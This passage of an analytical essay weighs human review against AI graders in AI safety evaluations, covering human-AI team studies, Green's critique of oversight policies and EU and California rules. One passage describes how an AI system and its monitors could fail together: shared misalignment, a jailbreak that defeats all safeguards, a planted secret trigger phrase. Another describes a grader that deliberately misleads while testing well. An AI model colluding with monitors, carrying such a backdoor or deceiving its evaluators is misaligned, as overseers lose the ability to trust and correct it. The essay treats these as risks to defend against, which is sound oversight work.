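AI help usually improved people's work, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, the two together did worse than the AI alone. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite compared two tasks with the same interface and an AI accuracy of 73% in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

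The pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, humans working with AI performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data for this update. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a second AI system audit further samples, but they warn that agreement between the two systems does not establish accuracy. Citing the −0.35 therefore means relying on the AI's work to some extent.

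These results are a good reason not to let reviewers freely overrule a grader that is better at the task, but they are weaker evidence for abolishing the check. The analyses measured overall performance, which can improve while the correction rate falls. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and laboratory tasks may not represent real work. In over 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Its average result is therefore weak evidence about a blind check in which a third person settles disagreements.

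The experimenters also knew the right answers, so they could tell whether people or the AI did better. A safety team has to learn this from careful human labels or known errors, and recheck it as the models change. A team that removes people altogether will have trouble noticing when the AI grader is no longer the better judge.

### Reasons to keep people that don't depend on accuracy

A human reviewer who is less accurate than an AI reviewer can still be useful if they fail in different ways. Clymer and colleagues list several reasons an AI system and the AI systems watching it could fail together. They may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, or they may all be misaligned and waiting for the same opportunity. A user may find a text that gets past the safeguards of all of them, or someone may have trained them to misbehave when they encounter a secret phrase. A secret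 phrase that disables an AI grader would not affect a person reading the transcript in the same way.

The strongest objection to letting an AI grader decide alone when it judges better than humans is that it might be deliberately misleading. Its good test record would then not show how it behaves when a real safety decision depends on it. But human review offers little protection against such a grader if the reviewer reads only what the grader selected. The objection is therefore a much stronger reason to have reviewers read random samples of raw transcripts than to have them sign off on summaries.

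People also have a claim to decide questions of value. Voudouris and colleagues include plural and contested values among the bottlenecks in human supervision, and a more accurate grader would not remove that bottleneck. Measurement alone cannot settle whether overwriting a supplier's record is a minor slip, or how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues give a probability of 0.1% as an example of an acceptable limit, and someone has to be accountable for choosing it. This is a strong reason for people to write the grader's criteria and decide on the release, but a weak reason for them to countersign thousands of individual scores.

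### When required oversight does harm

Human review could also do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents that require or recommend such oversight, for example when judges use software that predicts reoffending. Green concludes that most research shows people cannot perform the oversight described in these policies. They often follow bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

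Green argues that human oversight policies give false security and shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the companies behind the technology blamed its users. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as a second opinion that staff would review.

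The same could happen in the office-assistant audit. If wrongly clearing the payment-record transcript later caused harm, the reviewer's name would be on the decision. But other people designed the packet, chose the grader and allowed one afternoon for the review. The reviewer would also be easy to blame for the missing conversation at the chemicals supplier, even though nobody had shown it to them.

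Green would require written justification rather than simply removing people. Agencies would have to explain why an algorithm suits a decision and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would have to approve before an agency could use the algorithm. Green would let an algorithm decide alone, or nearly so, where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

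Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about individuals, where it can be hard to tell whether an official was right to overrule the algorithm. A safety team can measure its reviewers more easily because it can plant errors, so it has a better chance of meeting Green's demand for evidence and less excuse for not trying. Without that evidence, the safety case risks becoming what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

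### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

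Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act only requires the companies that provide AI systems to enable awareness of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them, but Article 14 does not make these organisations responsible for awareness of the bias, even though they control many of its causes, such as working conditions. Enforcement would also be difficult, because proving that a reviewer was biased often requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias. Awareness alone is unlikely to achieve much, given that warnings did not stop people from following wrong analyses in the DeepMind experiments.

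Article 14 has one stricter rule, for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, and it does not require the two people to form a view before seeing the system's answer.

Few reviewers of safety findings will come under Article 14. The article covers AI used in sensitive areas, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and in certain regulated products. The Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and a grader that a developer uses only to test its own models would not normally count as high-risk. The article also does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its start date at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for the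 regulated products.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier AI developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. But it leaves the review method to them, so each developer can decide whether its reviewers see the AI grader's verdict before making their own judgment and whether to test those reviewers with deliberately planted errors.
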